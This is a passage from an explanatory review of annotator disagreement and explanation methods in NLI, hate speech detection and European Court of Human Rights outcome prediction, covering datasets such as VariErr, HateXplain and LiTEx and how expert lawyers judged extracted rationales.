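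One of their examples shows how hard it is to draw that line. The premise is that an organisation hopes to take on 25 or 35 more people when a new building opens, and the hypothesis is that it already has a waiting list. Some annotators choose entailment and others neutral. Jayaweera and Dorr class this as ambiguity, but both groups may understand the premise the same way and disagree about how strong an inference must be to count as entailment, which clearer instructions might settle.

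Grammar is not a good guide to which items are disputed either. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) examined 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, a collection of NLI items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Each item had 100 labels. Features such as negation and words like "most" explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement.

### Separating variation from error

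Some annotators make mistakes. To identify mistaken labels, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators work on 500 ChaosNLI items in two rounds. In the first round, each annotator chose one or more labels for an item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, producing 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the pairs without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who chose it rejected their own reason in the second round.

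In one item, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5".

| Label | Reason | Accepted by its own author? | Accepted by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | No | 0 |
| Neutral | The premise says how low the price may be, not how high | Yes | 3 |
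| Neutral | The premise doesn't give a maximum | Yes | 3 |
| Contradiction | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5" | No | 2 |

Entailment and contradiction are both errors under the rule. But two of the other three annotators accepted the reason given for the contradiction label, so a rule based on their votes would keep it.

The next table shows how the choice of rule affects the whole dataset. It reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, in a version that gives partial credit when two annotators' sets of labels overlap.

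| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | Different labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their author | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the others | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that about 15% of the labels (129 of 878, counting each label once per item) were errors, as judged by the annotators who had assigned them. Many items still had more than one label after the researchers removed these errors, so mistakes explain only part of the disagreement.

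The rise to 0.69 is less informative than it looks, because deleting the labels that most other annotators reject will almost always increase agreement. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence, but annotators saw everyone's reasons before they judged their own, and some may have changed their minds to fit in. The method can also count a correct label as an error if only one annotator chose it and gave a poor reason.

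Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether a program could find the errors. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now old models, read the written reasons and rank the labels by how likely each was to be wrong. Of GPT-4's top 100 labels, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 for a random ranking and 47 for the best ranking based on the other annotators' judgements. Methods that used only the labels found 18 to 24. GPT-3.5 found only 21, so a model must be able to judge the reasons to benefit from them.

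### The same label for different reasons

Even when annotators choose the same label, they may have different reasons for it. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts written reasons for NLI labels into eight categories:

| Category | What the reason relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same person or thing |
| Syntactic | A change in sentence structure that keeps the meaning |
| Semantic | Related word meanings, such as synonyms or opposites |
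| Pragmatic | What a sentence implies or presupposes without saying it |
| Absence of mention | Information that the premise doesn't give |
| Logical structure conflict | Logical constraints, such as two things that can't both be true |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts, such as that fire is hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Social norms, customs and typical causes |

One person sorted the explanations for 1,002 items from e-SNLI, a dataset with three written explanations per item, into categories. For 613 items (61.2%), the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was highest for entailment (78%) and lowest for neutral (about 48%). The same person and a second person then independently sorted 201 explanations from other items and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.862.

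These figures may overstate how often people reason differently. "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as a logical conflict and "Tall and short are not the same" as a semantic one, although both could express the same thought. The researchers also split some long explanations into parts, so one person's reason could fall into two categories. The people who wrote the e-SNLI reasons were justifying labels that others had chosen, so their reasons show how many ways there are to defend a label, not necessarily why anyone chose it.

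Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, avoid this last problem by applying the categories to VariErr and to LiveNLI, a smaller dataset in which annotators also explained their own labels. The table shows how often two annotators' reasons for the same item fell into the same category.

| How four annotators split on the label | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four agreed | 76% | 62% |
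| Two against two | 56% | 60% |

In LiveNLI, annotators who all agreed on the label were hardly more likely to give the same kind of reason than annotators who split evenly. Some of the variation comes from personal habit. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%. Researchers have since used VariErr to train models that explain labels as a particular annotator would.

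Within-label variation affects any test that compares a model's highlight with a single human rationale. If one person's rationale for "Superb acting in a film that drags" is "Superb" and another's is "acting", a model that highlights only "acting" gets zero against the first and a perfect score against the second. Testers can compare the highlight with several rationales and count the best match, as *LiTEx* does when scoring written explanations. But every extra rationale makes a lucky match more likely, so testers should score random highlights against the same set for comparison. They also need to remove mistaken rationales, and VariErr's second round offers a way to do that.

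A perfect match between highlights doesn't prove that two people, or a person and a model, had the same reason. In an example from *LiTEx*, two explanations share the highlights "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One says that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other says that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. In another example, annotators highlight different words but give essentially the same reason.

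An experiment with language models also suggests that highlights leave out much of the reason. GPT-4o wrote explanations for the *LiTEx* items, and the researchers measured how close these were in meaning to human explanations, with 1 as the maximum. The score was 0.556 when the model received only the item and label, 0.554 when it first chose words to highlight, and 0.608 when it received the eight categories with examples. But the examples may have helped by showing the model how people phrase their reasons, and the model's highlights may have been worse than a person's.

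### More evidence can create more readings

If people disagree because a text leaves something out, supplying the missing information should reduce the disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 NLI items whose premises were captions of photographs. The same five annotators labelled each hypothesis first against the caption and later against the photograph. Each time, they gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

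Disagreement fell for 63 items but rose for 85. The researchers measured it by entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of annotators who chose label y. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes split evenly between two labels. The average was 0.47 for captions and 0.54 for photographs, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

One caption was "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the hypothesis was "A hunter is posing with his dog". All five annotators called this neutral because the caption didn't say whether the man was a hunter or was posing. With the photograph, two stayed with neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting, not posing, and one chose entailment because he was hunting. The photograph removed some uncertainty, but it also gave the annotators more details to judge by, and they relied on different ones. If a classifier has seen only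 part of a legal case, adding more facts could also increase disagreement.

For 170 items, the disagreement either grew, shrank or involved a different mix of labels. Riedler and colleagues compared each annotator's two reasons for these items, which gave 850 pairs of explanations:

| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 pairs were too short or vague to compare. When annotators kept their label, they changed their reason in 40% of the comparable pairs (157 of 391). A dataset that recorded only labels would not show these changes. The rate applies only to items where the pattern of disagreement changed, and is probably lower for the rest. Deciding whether two reasons are the same also takes judgement. One researcher classified all the pairs, and a second checked 101 of them and agreed on 89% (kappa 0.74).

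### Explaining one label against another

One of Choi's examples describes boats "guided by their experienced pilots". The hypothesis is "There is a lack of experienced pilots for these low-drafted craft". Of 100 people, 48 chose contradiction, 45 neutral and 7 entailment. A classifier trained on majority labels would learn that the answer is contradiction, and an attribution for "contradiction" wouldn't show that neutral was almost as popular.

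The classifier's own scores may also be nearly tied. Suppose that, for John and Anna, a classifier scores neutral 2.0, contradiction 1.9 and entailment −1.0, which gives probabilities of about 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. A contrastive explanation shows why the classifier chose neutral rather than contradiction. Numerically, it is an attribution for the difference between those two scores. If the attribution method is linear, as Shapley values and integrated gradients are, this equals the attribution for neutral minus the attribution for contradiction. The attributions below are invented and assume that all three scores are 0 at the baseline.

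| Word | For neutral | For contradiction | For neutral over contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| married | +0.9 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| not | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| couple | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| other words | +0.2 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Total | +2.0 | +1.9 | +0.1 |

An ordinary attribution for neutral would show "married" as the strongest support. The contrastive attribution shows that "married" supports contradiction even more, so it makes neutral less likely to win. The total of 0.1 shows that the result was close.

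Annotators' written reasons can also fail to justify one label over another. Hong and colleagues describe an item about whether an author's hunches were unrealistic. One annotator chose contradiction because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic". This is a good reason to reject entailment, but it supports neutral at least as well as contradiction. Another annotator chose contradiction because the author had given evidence for the hunches, which is at least an argument against neutral. Asking "why not neutral?" would expose the gap in the first explanation, which a general request for a reason does not.

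For John and Anna, a contrastive explanation in words might be "neutral, not contradiction, because the premise doesn't say that they are married to each other". Anyone with access to the classifier can test this by adding "to each other" to the premise. If the label stays neutral, the explanation is wrong about the classifier, even if it sounds sensible.

### Explaining uncertainty

Showing users the classifier's scores of 0.51 for neutral and 0.46 for contradiction at least lets them see the near tie. They still can't tell from the scores whether the text is ambiguous, because unfamiliar words or poor training could produce the same numbers.

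Riedler and colleagues measured how closely the uncertainty of 13 models that process text and images matched people's. They calculated the entropy of each model's label probabilities and compared it with the entropy of the human labels and with the annotators' lack of confidence. The median rank correlation was only 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs. Human disagreement can only be roughly estimated from five annotators, which probably lowers the correlations. The models also received instructions but no training on the task, so a classifier fine-tuned on many people's labels might do better.

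Annotators can also disagree without doubting their own labels. Their average confidence was 5.39 out of 6 for captions on which all five agreed, and 4.67 when they split three to two. Many were fairly sure of a label that others rejected, so an explanation that merely labels the case uncertain would not describe how either side sees it.

A classifier can express its uncertainty by giving a set of labels instead of one. The method that Riedler and colleagues used, a form of conformal prediction, works as follows:

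1. Run the model on separate items with known labels, and calculate 1 minus the probability it gives to each correct label.
2. Find the threshold that about 90% of these values fall below.
3. For a new item, include every label for which 1 minus the probability is below the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.6, a label needs a probability above 0.4, so the set for John and Anna would contain neutral and contradiction. The method assumes that each item has one correct label and aims to include that label about 90% of the time, so a set with two labels does not guarantee that both are defensible. One model, Molmo2-8B, gave a single label for every caption, although the annotators disagreed on 120 of the 225.

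To find where a classifier's uncertainty comes from, one can clarify part of the text and see whether the classifier becomes more certain. In the John and Anna example, the entropy of its probabilities is about 1.14 bits. If adding "to each other" changed the probabilities to 0.05 for neutral, 0.94 for contradiction and 0.01 for entailment, the entropy would fall to about 0.37 bits. If the premise "John and Anna are each married" also made the classifier confident, but in neutral, then its uncertainty would come from the two readings. If neither change made it more certain, the cause would probably be something else.

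Language models were bad at writing these clarified versions in 2023. When Liu and colleagues had people check them, only 32% of GPT-4's were judged correct, compared with about 90% of those by linguists. Newer models may do much better, but even a correct version may explain little. For "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added either that he therefore does follow his dreams or that he does not. Each addition forces one reading without identifying the source of the ambiguity, which is whether following his dreams is the mother's advice or the son's reason for ignoring it.

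## What happens when the right label depends on who is judging?

Rewriting an ambiguous sentence can reduce disagreement between annotators, but not when they understand a post in the same way and disagree about whether it is hateful. Such disagreements are common in hate speech detection, because people differ in how much hostility towards a group they find acceptable. Most classifiers need one label for each post, so researchers pool the annotators' judgements. They often pool the annotators' highlights as well, and how they do this affects whose reasons a classifier learns from.

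### HateXplain

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network. Three workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority's choice became the label. All three chose differently for 919 posts, which the researchers left out of their analysis. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.46, higher than in some earlier hate speech datasets but well below the conventional minimum of 0.667.

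When most annotators had called a post hateful or offensive, the researchers also asked people to highlight the words that could justify that label. Two or three people did this for each of these posts, highlighting between five and six words on average.

Annotators didn't have to explain why a post was acceptable, so if two call a joke hate speech and a third thinks the speaker is mocking bigots, the third person's reason doesn't appear in the data. The highlights also had to justify the majority's label, and the researchers couldn't always get the person who had labelled a post to highlight it. Some people may therefore have marked evidence for a label they would not have chosen. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, a study of sentiment and common-sense questions, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) avoided this problem by having annotators justify their own labels, because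 people often make mistakes when they explain other people's choices.

Mathew and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on the labels alone and another on the labels and highlights. The highlights seem to have made the second classifier fairer. It was better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones that mention the same group, scoring 0.807 against 0.762 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and the groups with the worst results count most. But its attention weights matched the human highlights less well, with a token-level F1 of 0.411 against 0.497.

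### Pooling the highlights

Suppose that three annotators read the invented post "Refugees are lazy and should go home".

| Annotator | Label | Words marked |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hate speech | Refugees, lazy |
| B | Hate speech | Refugees, should, go, home |
| C | Offensive | lazy |

A objects to an insult against a group, B to a demand that the group leave, and C to a rude word. The majority label is hate speech. There are three common ways to combine the highlights:

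| Word | Majority | Union | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| lazy | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| should, go, home | 0 | 1 | 0.33 each |
| are, and | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority rationale is "Refugees", "lazy", exactly what A marked. It leaves out B's reason, although B's vote helped decide the label. It includes "lazy" only because C also marked it, and C did not think the post was hate speech. The union keeps B's reason but treats a word that one person marked like a word that two people marked.

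The graded version records how many people marked each word, but not which words each person marked. The numbers would be the same if one annotator had marked all five words, another had marked "Refugees" and "lazy", and the third had marked nothing. None of the three versions records that A and B had different reasons for the same label.

Mathew and colleagues used a graded version. They averaged the highlights and turned the averages into weights that add up to 1:

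weight of word i = exp(mᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ / τ)

Here mᵢ is the share of highlighters who marked word i, and τ is a setting called the temperature. If τ is 1, "Refugees" gets a weight of 0.19, "home" gets 0.14, and even "and", which nobody marked, gets 0.10. If τ is 0.2, the weights are 0.38, 0.07 and 0.01. A low temperature therefore gives B's reason very little weight, much as a majority vote would.

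The majority version also depends on how the majority is counted. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, include a word if at least half of the people who highlighted the post marked it. If only A and B had highlighted the post about refugees, every word that either of them marked would pass, so the majority and the union would be the same. If three people had each marked a different word, no word would pass. The training procedure skips the highlights of such a post, so the posts where people's reasons differ most can have no influence on what the model learns to highlight.

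### Do graded highlights give better explanations?

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do better when their training data preserves disagreement. They used two datasets, HateXplain and HateBRXplain. The second contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts labelled as offensive or not.

| Dataset | Annotators per post | Alpha for labels | Alpha for highlights |
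|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (English) | 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain (Portuguese) | 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The Portuguese annotators were experts, chose between two labels instead of three, and read comments on one subject, so the difference between the datasets need not mean that Brazilians agree more about offence.

Muscato and colleagues trained models in two ways. Masked rationale prediction, which Kim, Lee and Sohn proposed in 2022, has two stages. The model first receives posts with half of the human marks hidden and learns to restore them, and then learns to classify posts. The other method is Eilertsen and colleagues' Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which trains for both goals together by minimising

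cost = classification error + α × average of (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the model's attention to word i, rᵢ is 1 if the word is in the pooled rationale and 0 if not, and α sets how much the highlights matter. The attention weights add up to 1, so the second term is lowest when the marked words share the attention equally and the other words get none. This term applies to just one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights. The model can therefore learn to produce human-looking highlights there while the other 143 sets draw on different words.

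The study measures plausibility, faithfulness and brevity separately. It uses two measures of plausibility. The overlap score counts a model's highlight as a match when more than half of the words in either the model's or the human highlight are in both. Ranking quality measures whether the model gives more attention to words that people marked than to words they didn't. The study measures faithfulness by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and brevity by how far the attention concentrates on a few words. Another score, label mismatch, compares the model's probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label, and is 0 if they are the same.

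Muscato and colleagues conclude that "softer" representations, meaning graded highlights and intermediate versions such as the union, do better on both the traditional measures and those designed for graded data. Their results for SRA on the Portuguese data mostly show the opposite. The two graded rows use different formulas for the distance between the model's attention and the human highlights.

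| Highlights used in training | Overlap | Token F1 | Ranking quality | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label mismatch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.454 | −0.036 | 0.061 |
| Union | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.259 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| Graded, soft loss | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 | 0.142 | 0.289 | 0.049 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.388 | 0.040 | 0.048 |

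Majority highlights do best on every measure except label mismatch and one version of comprehensiveness. They lead even on ranking quality, which Muscato and colleagues class as a measure for graded data. The graded models do better on label mismatch, as expected, because they were also trained on the shares of annotators behind each label. One graded model also does best on the version of comprehensiveness that fades words in proportion to the attention they receive instead of deleting them (0.554 against 0.430). All the SRA models score almost the same on brevity.

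The English results are closer. The better of the two graded models scores 0.530 on overlap, against 0.539 for majority highlights, but leads on token F1 (0.681 against 0.651) and ranking quality (0.798 against 0.753). The highest overlap score, 0.557, belongs to a model whose training highlights were randomly sampled words, which a better record of human disagreement can hardly explain. Label mismatch fell from 0.180 with majority highlights to about 0.12 with graded ones. But it also fell to 0.124 with the union and 0.131 with random words, though both of those models learned from ordinary majority labels. Something other than graded labels must therefore account for much of the improvement.

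The comparison may be unfair because it appears to set single runs against averages. Muscato and colleagues trained their models from one random starting point, but the explanation scores in their majority rows for SRA match, to three decimal places, the averages over five starting points that Eilertsen and colleagues had already published. In the Portuguese data, those five runs had a standard deviation of about 0.025 for overlap and 0.114 for comprehensiveness. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 0.716 and 0.429 in overlap, but it could easily explain the gap between 0.454 and 0.388 in comprehensiveness.

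The gap between majority and union is also odd, because with only two Portuguese annotators, a rule of "at least half" would make the two versions identical. Either Muscato and colleagues required both annotators to mark a word, or the gap has a cause other than the pooling method. The significance tests don't help here because they compare traditional scores with graded scores, not models trained on the two kinds of highlight.

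The results support keeping the annotators' votes when the aim is to predict how people will split over a post. They don't show that graded highlights make a better explanation, and a single averaged highlight can't present A's reason and B's reason as alternatives.

### Predicting each annotator's reason

Another approach is to predict each annotator's labels separately. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) tried this on VariErr, the inference dataset in which four annotators explained their own labels. To predict the labels an annotator would choose, their classifier combines three lists of numbers: one for the text, one that it learns for that annotator, and one for the annotator's age, gender, nationality and education.

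A language model writes the explanation. In the "post-hoc" version, it receives a prompt with the text, a description of the annotator, and label information. In the "bridge" version, a small network also converts the classifier's combined numbers into extra input for the language model.

| System | Macro F1 | Exact match with the annotator's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, from earlier work | 70.5 | not reported |
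| With post-hoc explainer | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| With bridge explainer | 93.9 | 92.4 |

Sarumi and colleagues credit the improvement to modelling the explanations. It is hard to see how that could improve the results, because neither explainer changes the classifier. In the post-hoc version, the explainer sends no training signal to the classifier, and in the bridge version the researchers freeze the classifier before training the explainer.

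A more likely cause is that the explainer receives the answer. Its training prompts contain the annotator's labels (the gold labels). At test time the researchers insert the classifier's probabilities into the prompt, but they don't say that they remove the gold labels. If the gold labels remain, a system could reach 90% or more by copying them. One of the post-hoc explanations that Sarumi and colleagues print does copy from its prompt, ending with "The model probabilities are (0.25, 0.22, 0.55)".

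The scores also look too high for the data. VariErr's annotators later rejected about 11% of their own label-reason pairs, so it would be remarkable for a system to predict an annotator's exact set of labels 92% of the time. This evidence is circumstantial, and because the baseline comes from an earlier paper, differences in training might explain part of the gap. Sarumi and colleagues could settle the question by reporting the classifier's own score from the same runs, and by putting wrong labels in the test prompts to see whether the output matches them.

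They also use "faithfulness" in an unusual sense, to mean how closely a generated explanation resembles the annotator's own, rather than how true it is to the classifier. They measure this by counting words shared in the same order, scoring similarity of meaning, and checking whether one explanation follows from the other.

Predicting an individual's reason may still be useful. A moderator learns more from seeing that one kind of reader would object to an insult and another to a demand for expulsion than from seeing an averaged highlight. But VariErr can't show whether this would work for hate speech. Its annotators disagreed about what follows from a sentence, and there were only four: three Chinese master's students and a German postdoctoral researcher. With so few people, the model can't separate the effect of nationality or education from personal habit.

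### Are human highlights a ground truth?

In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues question scoring a model's explanations against human ones when the task is subjective. Annotators judge a post from their own experience, so a high score shows agreement only with those annotators. Researchers often remove posts with low agreement from their datasets, such as the 919 excluded from HateXplain, but these posts may show where a concept such as sexism is contested.

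Overlap scores also weight all words equally. In one of Sen and colleagues' examples, a person explains why "He's not too bad" is positive by marking "not", "too" and "bad". A model that highlights "not" and "bad" gets the same score as one that highlights "too" and "bad", although the second omits the negation. Similarly, someone who marks only "terrible" in "women are terrible drivers" misses that the sentence is sexist because it generalises about women.

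Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that the choice of annotators matters even when annotators agree on the label. They recruited people from six groups, defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white), and compared their highlights for texts that all the groups labelled the same way. The highlights differed systematically between groups. The researchers also used attention and gradient methods to extract highlights from 16 language models, and these agreed best with the highlights of older and white annotators. Larger models did not agree better with people. The tasks were sentiment and common-sense questions, so the differences might be larger or smaller for hate speech, but a benchmark annotated mostly by one group could rank models differently from one with other annotators.

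Researchers can also mistake a difference in standards for an error. Eilertsen and colleagues identified 335 HateXplain test posts whose labels they considered doubtful. Removing these posts raised their model's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. The test set has roughly 2,000 posts, so the model must have disagreed with the official label on nearly nine in ten of those removed. Removing mostly posts that a model got wrong raises its score whether or not the labels were mistaken. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cases may be legitimate disagreements. VariErr's method, which asks the original annotators whether they stand by their reasons, would be a better way to tell these from errors.

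Despite their criticism, Sen and colleagues argue that human highlights can still show developers why people see a post as sexist or hateful, which parts of a definition cause disputes, and whose experience a model reflects. If women repeatedly mark a phrase that men pass over, developers learn something about how women read the phrase, and perhaps about a gap in their definition. This evidence doesn't depend on the women being right or on the classifier using the same words.

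To provide such evidence, however, a dataset has to record who made each highlight and include enough people from the groups concerned. A majority vote removes highlights that only a minority made. Averaging includes them, but if one person in three marked a word, the average doesn't show whether that person belonged to the group under attack or had misread the instructions. Sen and colleagues also note that a classifier might disproportionately harm another important group, the people whose posts it judges, but they leave the study of that group's needs to future work.

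### Whose standard should an explanation state?

A classifier trained on majority labels learns to predict what most of its annotators would say. It doesn't separately learn how a refugee or a free-speech campaigner would judge a post. If it labels a post about refugees as hate speech and explains that "refugees would find this threatening", the explanation may be true of refugees, but it isn't faithful to how the classifier chose the label.

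The majority's standard may be one that no annotator holds. Suppose a post counts as hate speech if it attacks a group and goes beyond legitimate criticism.

| | Attacks a group? | Goes beyond criticism? | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator applies the rule correctly, and each condition has majority support, yet most annotators reject the label. A classifier trained on the pooled labels would call this post acceptable, while an explainer trained on the pooled reasons would give reasons for calling it hate speech. Developers who pool labels and reasons separately can therefore train a system whose explanations contradict its decisions.

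The most accurate explanation gives both the standard and the evidence. For the post about refugees, it might state that the classifier predicts the label most annotators would choose, that "Refugees" and "lazy" raised the score most, and that one annotator in three chose a milder label for this post. Developers can check the claim about words with the faithfulness tests and the claim about annotators against the original votes. A new post has no votes, so the explanation would have to present the split as a prediction, and it should include one only if the developers have tested how well the model predicts such splits.

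If a platform removes posts under a written policy, someone whose post was removed can reasonably ask which condition of the policy it met. The annotators' majority label is evidence of how people apply the policy, but it doesn't identify that condition, and neither does a list of influential words.

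## Why do lawyers reject rationales that score as faithful?

A platform may treat a post as hate speech because most of its annotators would label it that way, but a court has to show which legal conditions a case meets. Classifiers that predict court decisions are therefore a demanding test of explanation methods. Researchers can measure whether the passages a method highlights affect the classifier's score, then ask lawyers whether those passages would justify the decision.

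### Predicting a decision from the facts

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. It first rejects complaints that fail its formal conditions, such as the requirement to try the national courts first. These "inadmissible" complaints make up about 90% of applications. For the rest, the Court decides whether the state violated the articles in question, such as Article 6 (the right to a fair trial). Its published judgment sets out the facts, the legal reasoning and the outcome. A classifier receives the facts and predicts "violation" or "no violation".

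*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the facts section as the facts as the Court sees them after hearing both sides, so it is not a neutral record. The judges also have the parties' arguments and evidence. Because the Court publishes the facts section with its decision, the wording may hint at the outcome.

According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), researchers predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy on 584 cases in 2016 and up to 82% on about 11,000 cases in 2019. But Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found serious errors in the labels of the 2019 dataset. The dataset listed 3,549 training cases as non-violations, but the Court had found no violation in only 652 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, so a classifier could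 do well by learning to recognise inadmissible complaints. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) notes that inadmissible cases tend to have shorter descriptions of the facts, and that the identity of the accused state also correlates with the outcome, though neither the length of the description nor the state's identity is a legal reason for a decision.

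### What the lawyers saw

Namazov and colleagues built a cleaner dataset with 1,573 violations and 1,573 non-violations. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, which reached an F1 of 0.77. They extracted rationales with MaRC and with Chrysostomou and Aletras's per-text extractor, which they changed to return several continuous passages of at least five tokens. The table compares these with simpler methods.

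| Method | Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | F1 from rationale alone | F1 without rationale (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Per-text extractor | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

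A normalised sufficiency of 0.61 means, roughly, that the classifier gets 61% of the confidence from MaRC's passages alone that it gains from seeing the full text instead of a blank one. Removing the passages takes away 78% of that gain. The per-text extractor does well on comprehensiveness but barely beats random scores on sufficiency, so only MaRC clearly scores as faithful on both measures.

MaRC's lead is less secure than it looks, because MaRC selects passages by optimising measures closely related to these two, and because the methods extracted different amounts of text. If the classifier gave MaRC's passages the same labels as the full texts, the F1 from the rationale alone would be 0.77, not 0.58. Namazov and colleagues also ran a remove-and-retrain test, which removes the same share of tokens for every method. Attention did best on that test, and the per-text extractor also beat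 MaRC.

The legal evaluation used ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. Expert A read the facts, knowing the outcome but not the Court's reasoning, and marked the passages that supported that outcome. Expert B saw only the passages extracted by MaRC, the per-text extractor or Expert A, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. "Sufficient" here refers to a lawyer's inference, not to the classifier's confidence.

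MaRC's passages failed both criteria in seven of the ten cases, and the per-text extractor's passages failed both in nine. Many were sentence fragments. For *Malayevy v. Russia*, which involved the sale of a flat and an eviction, the per-text extractor returned 25 fragments that Expert B called random words, including "agreement . 7 . on" and "gift . b . annulment".

Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which preserved the order of events. That order matters especially in Article 6 cases, where the complaint may be about the history of the proceedings. Expert A's rationales were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183) but came in fewer pieces (91 against 168). Namazov and colleagues describe Expert A's rationales as far more sufficient, but in their expert analysis they give no count to compare with the seven and nine failures.

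They also tested whether language models could replace Expert B. Llama 3.1 agreed best with Expert B on sufficiency, with a kappa of 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. The other kappas, for three models and several prompts, were between −0.23 and 0.30. When prompted with examples of Expert B's judgements in formal wording, Gemma 2 and Mixtral reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency but only about 0.2 with Expert B. Agreement among language models is therefore poor evidence that they judge as a lawyer would. These are older models, but Raina and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 graded written legal assessments. The models agreed with each other but only weakly matched trained law students' grades.

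Ten cases are very few. If they were a random sample, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%, and the difference between seven and nine failures is no evidence that MaRC is better. A single evaluator may also be unusually strict. An earlier version of the study offers some reassurance, because four experts judged individual passages from five cases. By majority vote, they found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of the per-text extractor's 170 supported the outcome.

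Using only violation cases creates another problem. If the classifier wrongly predicted "no violation" for one of the ten cases, MaRC would have searched for passages supporting that label, and Expert B would have been right to say that they didn't support a violation. An F1 of 0.77 suggests about two such errors in ten cases, unless the researchers excluded them. The evaluation also doesn't show how lawyers would judge rationales for "no violation".

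### Three explanations of the rejection

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. Expert B's verdicts don't fully support that conclusion, because they have at least three possible explanations.

The extractor may not accurately show what the classifier relies on, so the classifier might use legally relevant facts that the extractor fails to highlight. The conflicting results in the table and the remove-and-retrain test make this a real possibility, even for MaRC.

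Alternatively, the extractor may be accurate and the classifier may rely on legally irrelevant cues. Of the 25 fragments from *Malayevy*, 14 contain the number of a new paragraph. The classifier might use these numbers to estimate the length of the case, but the extractor might also favour numbers and full stops regardless of what the classifier uses. The new dataset excludes inadmissible cases, which removes one known reason why length would predict the label, but there may be others.

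*Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) gives some indirect support to the idea that classifiers use irrelevant cues. In the study, 41 final-year students predicted Article 6 decisions from the facts sections. They were right 51% of the time, while always answering "violation" would have been right 60% of the time. Law students who had studied or worked on the Convention did no better than computer science students. Namazov and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.76 on Article 6 cases, so it may use signals that people don't notice. But it was trained on 2,182 labelled cases, while the students saw the outcomes of only eight, and the two studies used different test cases.

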